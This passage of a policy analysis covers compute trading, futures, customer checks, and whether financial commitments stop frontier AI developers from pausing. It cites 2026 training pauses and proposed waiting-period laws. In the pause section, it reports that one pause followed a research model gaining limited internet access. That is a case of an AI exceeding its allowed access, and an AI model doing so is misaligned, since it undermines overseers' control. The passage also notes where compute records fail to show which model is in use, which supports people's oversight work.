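Trading also makes it harder to deny a user compute. A data centre can disconnect a customer at once, but in a market with many sellers the customer can try another, perhaps under a different name. Sellers can keep the customer out only if they check identities and share the names of customers they have refused. They can still do this when bidding is anonymous if buyers and sellers learn each other's identities before the deal closes, as they do on Fluence's marketplace.

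### How trading reveals use

A standard unit of compute would make it easier to add up a developer's purchases. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million H100-hours. If a developer bought them from ten providers, each would sell about 11 million hours, and none would know that the total had reached the threshold. Private contracts supply almost all frontier compute today and leave no shared record, but an exchange that recorded all ten sales in the same unit could add them up.

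Providers already count chip-hours to bill their customers. They may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. A government could use these billing and traffic records to choose which developers to question, although the records don't show whether a model is dangerous.

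Lenders could add to these records. A lender that accepts chips as collateral needs to know that they exist and that nobody else has a claim on them. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would give each AI chip a unique identifier. A registry built to stop owners from pledging the same chips twice could also be used to track chips, if regulators had access to it.

TSMC and ASML would remain chokepoints no matter how many companies rented out compute. IAPS also cites an estimate that about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States, where the government has more direct authority over data centres than export rules give it abroad. A large exchange could become another chokepoint. Compute Desk, for example, plans to test clusters before they change hands, and such a service could also check the buyer.

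### Customer checks for futures and for chips

These checks on use would not apply in the same way to a cash-settled future, because it delivers no chip time. The reasons to identify the buyer would be the usual financial ones, such as preventing money laundering, sanctions evasion and market manipulation.

The CFTC asks whether compute markets raise "heightened" concerns about money laundering and customer identity compared with older commodities, and what difficulties brokers would face in running the checks American law requires. A futures broker can verify a trader's name and source of funds without learning anything about chips, while a data centre that verifies its tenants need not learn who holds futures.

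The CFTC also asks whether exchanges should have information-sharing arrangements with every marketplace and compute provider whose prices feed an index. This question could do more for oversight of AI, because the arrangements regulators want for catching manipulation could also reveal how much capacity is in use. Another question is how to estimate the supply available for delivery, which exchanges use to limit the size of traders' positions. A good estimate would require someone to count compute more carefully than anyone does in public today. Providers might respond by disclosing less, a possibility the CFTC also asks about.

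Contracts that deliver chip time need both identity checks and screening of how the chips will be used, because the buyer makes a payment and gains access to controlled technology. Herman (2026), in *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, proposes linking the two checks for investment funds. That makes sense for a fund that finances data centres or takes delivery of compute, but a fund that holds only cash-settled futures has no chip use to screen.

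### Whether debt makes it harder to slow down

Even a government with complete information may hesitate to stop work on which hundreds of billions of dollars depend, and a developer may hesitate too. Payments on loans, leases and take-or-pay contracts fall due whether or not anyone trains a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in 2026, however, so such commitments do not make slowing down impossible.

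| Developer | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

Axios reported OpenAI's August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI described the second pause in its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, where it said a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

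The rent on a delayed training run is small by these companies' standards. Anthropic's largest initial training run could be done with 200 megawatts. At $12 million per megawatt per year, a six-week delay would cost about $276 million in rent, or 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure between July and September. If the next run needed five times as much power, the same delay would cost about $1.4 billion.

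Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the training pause and can use spare chips to serve customers. At $50 million per megawatt per year, 200 megawatts would bring in about $1.15 billion over six weeks if enough customers were waiting. While compute is scarce, a short training pause therefore hurts Anthropic more by delaying its next model than by leaving chips unused. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that pause could cost it more in sales.

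A longer or broader pause would be much harder to afford. If Anthropic stopped all research for three months and research took 60% of its compute, it would have to find another use for about $6 billion of capacity. It has enough cash to absorb that cost once. OpenAI could absorb less, because it already spends far more than it earns. Either company might also lose funding it hasn't yet received. For example, part of Google's promised investment in Anthropic depends on revenue targets, and new investors may pay less for a company that has stopped improving its models.

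The 2026 pauses show that commitments of this size don't prevent short, partial pauses, but they provide little evidence about whether such commitments would prevent longer ones. Debt could explain why the pauses were so short, but so could competition or the time it took to fix a particular problem.

### A waiting period that keeps the chips busy

Amodei's November essay also proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

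The waiting period fits the industry's financing unusually well because it restricts what a developer does with one model but lets it keep using its chips. During the wait, the developer could serve customers and continue its research with older models, so it could still pay its cloud bills. Supporters can call this practical, and critics can reply that a developer with enormous commitments has proposed a slowdown it can afford. Both can be right, and by the AI Futures Project's estimates, the wait would affect timelines much more than Anthropic's six-week training delay.

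Compute records would be almost useless for enforcing it. An hour on a chip looks the same in a provider's bill whether the developer's old model or its new one is doing the research, so evaluators inside the companies would have to check which model is in use. Compute records would be more useful if the government blocked a training run, because a provider could see whether a large cluster was still running. Contracts would then also need to settle who pays for the idle chips, and few of their terms are public.

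### Reselling the idle hours

A liquid market could make it cheaper for an AI developer to pause. Suppose a developer has reserved 200 megawatts of compute and decides not to use it for six months, but still owes $1.2 billion in rent. If it can resell the time at 80% of what it pays, it recovers $960 million and the pause costs $240 million. A developer that could count on reselling might agree to a pause it would otherwise resist, and a government might be more willing to order one.

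Today's open markets are too small for this. At about 460 chips per megawatt, the developer would have 92,000 chips to rent out, 15 times as many as Fluence's marketplace had when it opened. It would have to find a large tenant privately, as SpaceX did, and its own contract would have to allow a sublease. Some commitments wouldn't fit a market for GPU-hours, such as the ordinary processor capacity described in DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*.

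The more serious problem is that the highest bidder for a large cluster is likely to be another frontier developer. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI rented its chips, Anthropic would save money and OpenAI would go faster. Resale therefore makes it cheaper for one company to pause but does little to slow the field.

If all the leading developers paused together, none of them would take over the others' chips for training, but they would earn much less from reselling their compute. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 38% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If 60% of that went to research and they all stopped that research at once, more than a fifth of the world's AI compute would need another use, and rental prices would probably collapse. Selling futures beforehand could protect a developer from that fall in prices, but lenders to neoclouds would have a strong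 reason to oppose the pause.

Developers that slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* noted that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

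A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would reduce this risk, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. It would also prevent a developer that waited from losing ground to American rivals that didn't. Developers abroad could still continue on chips they owned or could rent.
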